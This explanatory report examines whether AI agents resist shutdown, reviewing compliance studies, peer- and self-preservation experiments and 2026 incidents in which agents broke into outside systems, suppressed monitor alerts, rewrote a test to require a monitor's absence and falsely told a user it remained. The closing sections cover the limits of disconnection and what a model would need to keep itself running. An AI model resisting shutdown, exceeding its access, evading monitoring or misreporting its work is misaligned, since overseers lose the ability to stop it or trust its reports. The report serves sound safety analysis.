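| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
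|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of genuine shutdown requests, probably because it couldn't verify who had sent them rather than because it was resisting shutdown. It also ignored 31 of the 32 planted requests, and it complied every time once it could check who was asking. Some of that improvement may be due to the written instructions that came with the signature check, which set out the model's options. Without the check, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine requests, but anyone able to plant text in its data could usually stop it.

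Doubts about authority do not explain all of the non-compliance. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was valid. That is about 180 out of 21,000 responses. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in those sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, so not all of the non-compliance was defiant.

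A separate AI model sorted the models' explanations for not complying. On Terminal-Bench 2, 38.6% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious and 22.0% put the task first. In the developers' sessions, 25.8% put the task first. Some models treated a warning that their budget was nearly used up as a reason to hurry, although it included an instruction to stop at once. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons do not establish a model's motive, and their "other" category could contain some appeals to survival.

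Compliance varied with the wording of the message, which is a better clue to why models resist. In all three collections, models were most likely to comply when told that the team had cancelled the task. In the developers' sessions, they failed to comply with 0.3% of cancellations, compared with 2.7% of plain orders to stop. A cancelled task no longer needs finishing, so we would expect this pattern if models resist in order to complete their work.

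### Resistance with no task to protect

Several studies have tried to remove the task. Anthropic's 2025 "Agentic Misalignment" experiments tested 16 models. In one well-known case, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon, and took harmful action against the supervisor to prevent it (recounted in Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). In another condition, the researchers gave the models no goal, and the emails described the replacement model as having the same priorities but performing better. Most models still acted to avoid being replaced.

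The models' written reasoning varied. Sometimes they did not seem to consider the replacement in any detail, and mostly reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others wrote that they doubted the new system had the same priorities, or that they distrusted the executive behind the plan. Some directly cited the importance of self-preservation. Anthropic could not say how much of the behaviour was due to a desire to survive, poor reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up, and suspected a mixture. Removing the assigned goal did not remove every goal, because a model could still infer from the emails that it was there to serve the company.

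In 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether AI models would protect another AI system. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3, tasks that would shut down another model if completed. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario in which a fictional company tells Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. Nobody asked the models to protect the other system or gave them an incentive to do so. The models knew only from context that they had worked with it before. All seven interfered, at rates of up to 99%.

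The researchers call this behavior "peer preservation". The goal of completing the task cannot explain it, because a model pursuing only that goal would have gone ahead with the shutdown. It also isn't self-preservation in the ordinary sense, since the model itself was not under threat. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) points out that this behavior could matter to businesses that use one AI agent to supervise and assess another. The supervising agent might not report a failing agent if it expected the report to lead to a shutdown.

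Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) suspect that what looks like loyalty is a statistical imitation of how people treat each other. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thought it more defensible to say that models are "just doing weird things" that deserve further study. A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, reports the same behaviour inside Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which programmers use for real work. It also adds explicit instructions to comply, which it says the models defied. These changes make it harder to attribute the behaviour to an artificial test environment or unclear orders, but they don't rule out imitation.

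The largest effect with a published control comes from a September 2026 study by Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff, of the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford. They tested 17 models in groups of agents whose only task was to look around their computer environment, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026). Agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of these runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

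The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

- Interference became more common when there were more agents, and when the shutdown seemed more final.
- It became less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger to the group.
- An explicit ban on interfering reduced it but did not end it.
- Presenting shutdown as a routine procedure reduced it considerably across all the models.
- Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped it almost completely, but it rose again if the task itself triggered the shutdown.

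Giving the agents an unrelated task made them less likely to interfere, which is surprising if resistance comes from wanting to finish work. Perhaps agents told only to look around treat a pending shutdown as the one thing that calls for action, while agents with a task ignore it. This would not explain why agents protected strangers less, which suggests that the relationship between the agents also matters. Most deployed agents have a task, so the 38.3% is a poor guide to how often they would interfere in practice.

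Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) claims in its headline that AI agents sabotaged their own shutdown and spoke of murder, but according to etailment they were protecting another agent. Readers of the headline would take the study as evidence of a survival instinct, which it did not set out to test.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, set out to measure self-preservation with a test that involved no sabotage. They asked 23 models to decide whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model decided twice, once as the existing system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. A model that considered only the scores would make the same decision in both roles. The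 self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the existing system when it played that system and switching to the replacement when it played the replacement.

For 13 of the 23 models, the rate was above 40%. It was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that does not reason before answering and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models did not reliably do better: the rate was 20.3% for GPT-5.1 but 61.3% for GPT-5.2. When playing the old system, models would cite the cost and risk of switching, then dismiss the same concerns when playing the new one. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better and the decision could reasonably go either way.

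A model that chose at random would favour its own role in both versions 25% of the time, so rates around that level may look more significant than they are. But it would also vote against its own role in both versions 25% of the time, and Migliarini and colleagues found that this hardly ever happened. The bias is therefore real, but calling it self-preservation is questionable. A model that argued for whichever role it was given would favour itself 100% of the time, even with no stake in the outcome. A model in the role of the replacement has no existing position to preserve, and most models still favoured themselves in that role as soon as the new system was even slightly better.

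Reasoning before answering reduced the bias in the models where the researchers could vary the reasoning. The bias fell from 85.6% to 41.6% in one Qwen model, and from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. If the bias came from models working out that survival serves their goals, more reasoning should, if anything, have increased it. The drop fits better with a habit of defending an assigned role, which reasoning partly corrects.

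### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In the 1960s and 1970s, several research teams believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee named Nim, reviewed his video recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. In his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

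In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, risks repeating these mistakes. They wrote the paper at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They criticize researchers for relying on striking anecdotes, leaving out control conditions, not saying clearly what would count as evidence, and describing models as if they had minds. They say they want better methods because the risks should be taken seriously.

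Contrived scenarios are a related problem. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, the researchers told each model to achieve its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered, then showed it that its developers wanted something different and that it could achieve its goal by disabling their oversight. Some models did so. This shows that they can, but it is little evidence of how often they would without such strong encouragement. Similarly, when a trainer cued the chimpanzee Nim, it was impossible to tell what Nim would have signed without the cue.

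The later studies answer some of these criticisms better than others. DeepMind's test comes closest to Terrace's recount. The team ran each version hundreds of times. Before running the wiped-and-replaced version, they stated what a survival drive would predict, and the prediction failed. The Stuttgart and Oxford study has control runs and changes one feature at a time. Christopher Summerfield co-wrote both that study and the critique. Biyani and colleagues avoid much of the contrivance by inserting their requests into real programming sessions. They use the term "non-compliance", which assumes nothing about what a model wants.

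Migliarini and colleagues built in a control by giving the same model the same figures in both roles. They specify that "self" implies no consciousness, but are less careful when they call models' preference for their own product line "tribalism". Anthropic's experiments compare conditions, but use an elaborate plot in which the emails contain both a threat and a means of countering it. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz scenarios usefully vary the relationship between the two models, although the term "peer preservation" already suggests a motive.

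*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) assessed 19 earlier studies more formally. Three of its authors separately judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered all aspects of it, and whether its results would generalise to real use. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that the claim is true. No study scored highly on generalising to real use. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and its authors suspect that their selection favours striking results, since studies that find nothing attract less attention.

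Uuk and colleagues also point out that better evidence may be impossible to get responsibly, because a fully realistic test of whether a system would escape human control would have to give it a real chance to do so. Evidence about the most dangerous behaviour is therefore weak partly because researchers take sensible precautions, and its weakness is not a sign that the behaviour is unlikely.

Thorstad doubts a different step. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. But arguments about extinction depend on systems resisting shutdown even when continuing would lead to catastrophe, and a model that carries on with maths problems harms nobody. A catastrophe would hinder many goals, so a system might resist shutdown when little is at stake but accept it when continuing would be catastrophic.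 No experiment described here tests that. The Anthropic results count somewhat against him, because the models knowingly did harm to avoid replacement, though only to one fictional person.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes all of these rates harder to interpret. The more familiar worry is that a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, so tests understate the problem. Published tests can also end up in the training data for later models, which may then recognise the scenario and the answer people want.

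Artificial scenarios can also bias the results toward more resistance. Gemini often suspected that getting past the shutdown notice was the real puzzle, and a model that thinks this may resist because it believes the researchers want it to. A model could also respond to an obviously fictional scene by continuing the story, and stories about AI systems facing shutdown tend to involve a struggle.

The two biases can distort results by a large margin. Suppose a model would resist 10% of real shutdowns and recognises 60% of test runs as tests. If it always complies in the runs it recognises, researchers will see resistance in 0.4 × 10% = 4% of all runs. If it treats those runs as puzzles and resists in half of them, they will see 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. The measured rate is therefore less than half the true rate in the first case and more than three times the true rate in the second.

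Reading the model's reasoning helps to tell these cases apart, but only when that reasoning is reliable. Summerfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The models often used the hint, but mentioned it in only 20 to 30% of those cases. A model could likewise suspect that it was being tested and act on that suspicion without mentioning it. This weakens the conclusions DeepMind could draw from reading Gemini's reasoning, but not those from changing the instructions, because Gemini's behaviour changed regardless of what it wrote.

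Researchers disagree about how well models can recognise tests. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models, when asked, could distinguish test transcripts from real conversations with high accuracy. Uuk and colleagues looked at the broader idea of situational awareness and rated the evidence that models have it "weakly implausible". They note that models may only be repeating facts about themselves from training, and that this rating was the most sensitive of all their ratings to how strictly they scored the studies. A model may not need much self-knowledge to recognise that a maths quiz with a sudden shutdown notice is odd.

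One solution is to make tests harder to recognise. In Biyani and colleagues' study, outside judges found tests based on real developers' conversations significantly harder to identify as tests than those based on benchmarks. The non-compliance rate in those conversations was 1.4%, between the rates on the two benchmarks. There is therefore no sign that models behaved much better or worse when the test was more obvious, but the tasks also differed, which could have hidden an effect in either direction.

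### Four explanations compared

Task completion and unclear instructions are closely related explanations for shutdown resistance. A model that has both a task and an order to stop has to decide which comes first, and if its instructions are unclear, the decision depends on habits formed in training. The two explanations lead to different predictions for what a model does once the order is clear. Biyani and colleagues found a few models that verified a shutdown request and then carried on because their work was nearly finished, which unclear instructions alone would not explain.

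In role-play, a model behaves as it expects a certain character to behave in a certain kind of scene. Training can easily shape that character. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model on short answers that explain why its continued operation matters. When another AI system later brought up shutdown or replacement, the model argued against it, citing unfinished work and working relationships that would be lost. In one conversation, which a judging model scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model did not refuse or deceive.

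Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained models on different sets of written principles. Training on principles drawn from Aristotle's ethics, which stress autonomy and self-worth, made models more inclined to resist human control, and more training strengthened the effect. Training on principles of deference to people made models less inclined to resist, but also made it easier for users to get help with something harmful. A company could therefore increase shutdown resistance unintentionally by training a model to have what sounds like a good character.

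If a model resists shutdown because it is role-playing, the resistance can still be harmful, but changing how people present the shutdown may help more than trying to counter a survival instinct the model doesn't have.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Results that fit | Results that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Resistance stops when the task is finished or cancelled | Full compliance in DeepMind's test once the answers were in; fewest failures after a cancellation in Biyani and colleagues' tests | Models gave up their task to protect another model in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study |
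| Unclear instructions | Resistance stops when the model knows who is asking, what takes priority and how to comply | Compliance rose from 84% to 100% in DeepMind's test; Fable 5's failures fell from 23% to zero on Terminal-Bench 2 | Some models continued after verifying the request; a ban only partly worked in the Stuttgart and Oxford study |
| Role-play | Resistance depends on the character and the drama of the scene | Less interference when shutdown was routine; models argued for whichever role Migliarini and colleagues gave them | Some models put the task first during ordinary programming work, with little drama |
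| Self-preservation | Resistance continues with no task and clear orders, and is strongest when the model itself faces permanent replacement | Most models resisted replacement in Anthropic's test without an assigned goal | Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied even when told they would be wiped and replaced |

No single explanation covers every row. For agents doing ordinary work, task completion and doubts about the request explain most of what researchers have seen, and resistance rates are low when the model can check who is asking. Role-play best explains the much higher rates in scenes with threatened colleagues and final goodbyes. The case for self-preservation rests mainly on Anthropic's test condition in which models were given no goal, and their reasoning there included several other explanations.

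A more decisive test would give a verified order for permanent replacement to a model that has finished its work and has no companions or dramatic story around it. Researchers could compare its response with how it handles the same order for an unrelated system, in a setting it does not recognise as a test. If it resisted only its own replacement, the difference could not be explained by a drive to complete tasks, unclear instructions or a general tendency to protect AI systems. DeepMind's versions came close, but its models either had an unfinished task or faced only an ordinary shutdown, and Gemini took the scenario for a puzzle.

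## Have AI agents defied their operators outside experiments?

AI agents broke rules on real computer systems many times in 2026, but no agent is known to have resisted an order to shut down in any of the year's main incidents. Talk of "rogue" agents blurs the difference between resisting shutdown and merely exceeding instructions, for instance by entering a database after being denied access. An agent that doesn't resist shutdown can still do a lot of damage, but people who notice the damage can stop it.

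### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and ran the test, called ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents were meant to solve each problem themselves, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they got onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might have the solutions, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

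The agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement that the agents also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and Hugging Face went public on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

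OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents in separate training runs began leaving each other notes on an internal system, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the ExploitGym agents. The staff on call investigated and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the internal system, OpenAI took it offline and revoked their access. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave notes and a new way onto the internet.

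This part of the incident looks most like defiance, but the agents that got back in belonged to later test runs than the ones OpenAI had locked out. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained during the weeks when the notes and the internet access were available, so its agents may have been repeating a habit rather than reacting to the lockout.

OpenAI did not try to stop the agents permanently until 20 July, and it mentions no attempt by the agents to prevent the shutdown in its account of the response. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

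However, ending a run did not undo what its agents had left behind, so the intrusion could continue without any of them keeping itself running. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. On 19 July, agents from a different model had used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access.

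### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching Australia's public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, denied it some of the information, the agent got around the restrictions. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that it "didn't accept no for an answer", according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). The "no" was a website's automatic refusal, not an order from a person. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew what was happening, so neither could have told the agent to stop.

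The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It also wrote files to an internal server. The portal does not hold patients' medical histories or bank details, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records. Albanese said the activity might also have affected three other government health-related websites, but investigators had not confirmed this.

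OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past activity for misbehaviour. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI took another 30 days to notify the Australian agency responsible, by emailing a public mailbox. OpenAI said it spent that time validating and investigating the facts. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. The government's own systems had also missed it, and he said the investigation would look into why.

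### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI runs monitors that watch its internal agents for misbehaviour and alert staff. In two cases in early October, agents weakened these monitors while doing ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account.

On 3 October a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback in Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post anything there while it searched. When the monitor that sent automatic safety alerts stalled, the agent first decided that this rule did not cover those alerts. A second agent, to which it had delegated part of the work, agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording problems but no longer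 alerted anyone to them. The main agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, a user asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to copy part of an existing program without changing the user's current tools. Another agent had told the Astra agent never to disable the monitor. When the Astra agent handed the work to a subagent, it weakened the instruction to keeping monitoring "as appropriate", and it and the subagent then treated the looser wording as permission to remove the monitor. The subagent also replaced a test that checked that the monitor was present with one that required it to be missing. When the user asked whether the monitor was gone, the Astra agent wrongly said it was not.

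OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October and gave neither its highest severity rating. No automatic system stopped either run, and the known harm was to the monitoring.

Nobody was trying to shut down either agent, so neither was resisting shutdown. But these cases are closer to shutdown resistance than the break-ins are, because people will not stop an agent if the warning never reaches them. The false answer matters for the same reason. That answer could have been a mistake, since a subagent did the work, but the Astra agent itself had treated the instructions as permission to remove the monitor.

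### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on things its Claude models had done to other organisations' websites. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. The report puts the behaviour into four categories: running commands on someone else's server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and getting around limits on Claude's own web tools. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

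Most of these incidents began when an agent ran into an obstacle. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a way to run its calculation on the university's server. An unreleased model was asked to complete a practice copy of a government form, but submitted the real form when the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them.

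In one test, Anthropic did ask Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted the form several times. It expected another confirmation page, so it seems to have misjudged which step was final. Such a mistake can still have irreversible effects, but it is a different problem from refusing to stop.

In the best-known case, Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, it came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a message claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in, but did not forbid submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic thinks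 the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone, but says this view may change. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic found the tip on 28 September.

Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the ones it disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. In one case, the model stopped its attack after identifying the target as a real organisation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Anthropic called this encouraging but said it needed to do more testing.

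| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Public learned of it | Did the agent resist being stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | No known resistance, though later agents regained access that OpenAI had revoked |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September | No, nobody tried to stop it |
| Weakened monitoring | Early October | 6 October for the Astra case | 20 October | No, but both agents made it harder to notice a reason to stop them |
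| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | No, nobody tried to stop it |

### Bad engineering, learned cheating or loss of control?

Yann LeCun told Fortune in October that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and called the incidents "totally preventable" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). On this view, incidents should mostly stop once companies build better test environments, and the next one will probably come from another badly isolated test.

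Some of the evidence supports LeCun. A configuration error caused Anthropic's July incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of recent internal tests found no model breaking out of the company's isolation tools, although models had used gaps that people had left in them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked systems outside the task. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and software that customers get could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of its previous level.

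But better isolation would not have prevented every incident. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet after researchers deliberately gave it access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards. The institute found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

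The October monitoring cases are even harder for LeCun to explain. OpenAI uses a second model to review its coding agents' riskier actions, and says this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions OpenAI tested from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI already required the reviewer for all internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. Yet no automatic system stopped either October run. LeCun also blames poor human oversight, and could say these runs were another example of it. But if every failure of oversight counts as bad engineering, no future incident could be evidence against his explanation.

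An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two longtime sceptics of environmental doom, argues that the danger is real, even though there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It says that models learned to cheat because cheating that went undetected in training earned a reward, and that impossible tasks and very large computing budgets made the habit worse. If so, the next incident will again involve an agent taking a shortcut to a result that someone asked for, most likely when the honest route is blocked. Sealing off one test environment would not be enough, because the model would carry the habit into others.

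OpenAI's data fit this explanation well. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed in their notes to each other, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that the research model had probed off-limits systems increasingly often during one of its training runs, and that the probing had sometimes earned a reward.

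Anthropic tested the same idea by training a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model then tried to escape from its test environment, attack other systems and evade safety monitoring. It had not done so to a comparable degree before this training, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour, but Anthropic does not think it is the only cause.

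The essay is less convincing when it says that every high-profile incident happened in settings designed to test models' limits, because the October agents were doing routine engineering. One of Anthropic's cases also happened outside testing, when a company researcher was using Mythos 5 and the model took data from a state agency's database without paying.

Others see the incidents as an early form of loss of control. Coxon, for example, described the Hugging Face breach as a warning shot. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called the Medicare breach "a significant escalation in seriousness" compared with similar incidents in the preceding months. If they are right, more capable models will cause more serious incidents even as companies fix each gap, and agents will increasingly interfere with monitoring and other means of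 control.

The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as a situation where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and none of these incidents meets that definition. OpenAI contained the Hugging Face agents within hours of realising what they had done. But for the twelve days before that, agents were acting on the internet in ways that nobody had authorised and nobody in charge understood. People who see this as an early form of loss of control are extrapolating from those twelve days. Their case depends on whether future agents will be harder to notice and to stop, and the 2026 incidents provide more evidence about how hard agents are to notice than about how hard they are to stop.

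The October cases could help to decide between these explanations, but OpenAI admits that it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for them. It has suggested that they may be "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). It is also investigating whether its models tend to evade monitoring in particular, and plans to use paired tests to find out. For example, researchers could give agents the same copying job twice, once with the monitor missing from the program they are copying and once with another required component missing. If agents removed both equally often, the problem would be careless reading of instructions. If they removed the monitor more often, it would be much harder to blame the test environment or an ordinary shortcut.

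Anthropic is also unsure about motives. In its September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, it found that Claude tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic considered these problems more serious than the forms it had described before. These findings describe Claude's behaviour but do not establish what caused it. According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), the company also warns that a model's own explanations cannot reliably establish its motives.

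### How often does this happen?

The disclosed incidents show that agents sometimes do these things, but not how often. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but most of those runs may never have had a live connection to misuse. If only 10,000 did, the rate among them would be 1 in 2,500. The rate also depends on how a company counts incidents, since one of the four covers attacks on a real company's website in four separate runs.

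The disclosure dates are just as misleading. Anthropic said on 30 July that it had begun its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and that the first incidents it found went back to April. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach by reviewing old activity. The run of disclosures between July and October therefore partly reflects when companies started looking, and would be weak evidence that agents had suddenly become worse.

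Outsiders detect only some of these incidents. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, and the research lab Transluce recorded a failed attack by agents, presumably OpenAI's, on the US Department of Education's website. But the Australian government missed the Medicare breach, and the Philadelphia police learned where their tip had come from only when Anthropic told them. Mint reports that one expert on AI systems suspects the leading companies have missed or not disclosed other incidents.

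Many of the known cases, however, come from tests in which companies turned off safeguards, gave models unusually long to work or set tasks that may have had no solution. Customers' agents rarely face all these conditions at once, so the rate is probably higher in such tests than in ordinary use.

The absence of shutdown resistance from these incidents is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because in most of them nobody ordered the agent to stop. Staff would probably notice an agent that openly ignored such an order, but an agent that avoided one by hiding its actions might never appear in a company's report. On 9 October the Trump administration said that AI companies must now notify anyone affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The number of known cases may therefore rise even if agents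 behave no worse.

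## Could people still switch off a system that resisted?

The sceptic's best argument is that people own the computers AI models run on and can disconnect them. The way agents work supports this, because a model acts only through the program that carries out its requests. The law professor Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model's plan to avoid shutdown achieves nothing until the program executes it. People can stop the program by revoking its passwords, closing its accounts or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes.

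People can usually switch off a single agent running on one machine, as long as the controls are out of the agent's reach. Models could sabotage shutdowns in experiments because the researchers had left the shutdown mechanism where the models could access it.

A developer can also switch off one of the world's most capable models for every user, at least when the model does nothing to prevent it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, which had been public for three days, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access did not return until 1 July.

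### Where disconnection gets harder

An agent usually depends on equipment and services that several companies control. Perez lists six places where people could intervene, and none of them stops everything:

| Where people intervene | What can carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| The agent's access to tools | The program, which may retry or find another tool | Company using the agent |
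| The server running the agent's program | The program, if someone or something restarts it elsewhere | Company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The program, with its earlier requests still in progress | Model provider |
| The processors | Chips already sold, because export controls cover buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The electricity supply | Anything the agent has set going on other systems | Utility or data centre |

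No intervention at any of these points takes back a message, reverses a payment or restores an altered record.

Agents are also harder to shut down one by one when there are many of them. About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages during the Hugging Face incident, and 700 of them joined the attack. If responders had to end 700 processes one at a time, with an independent 99% chance of success on each, they would miss seven on average and have less than a 0.1% chance of ending them all. Cutting off the model that all 700 agents relied on would stop new instructions from reaching any of them. The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest when every agent depends on servers that one company controls.

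Automatic restarts complicate even that case. Operators of large online services commonly use software that replaces any program that crashes, so customers don't notice the fault. To keep an AI agent off, people must also stop the software that would restart it. Otherwise the agent can come back without having resisted shutdown.

The developer has less control over copies on other people's machines. If a customer runs the model on its own servers, the developer can end the licence but has to rely on the customer to turn the model off. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download and run them, and withdrawing the original file doesn't remove existing copies. Each copy needs a computer that somebody owns, so people can disconnect any copy they find, but finding them all may be impossible. None of the laws that Perez surveyed applies to the websites that distribute models.

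A system can also become hard to switch off because people need it. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the toxic release it was meant to prevent, so trained staff have to shut the plant down in a set order. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that controls a country's energy supply diverts power from the plants that produce most of the country's drinking water. Even after people halt the agent, the plants take days to come back. In a case like this, people would still have a working off switch, but they might hesitate to use it, which could leave a harmful system running.

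### Could a model keep itself running?

To keep running after its owner shut it down, a model would need a copy of its weights somewhere the owner could not reach. It would also need suitable processors, a way to pay for them or steal access to them, and the ability to repair faults and stay hidden for as long as people were looking for it. If it lacked any one of these, it would eventually stop running.

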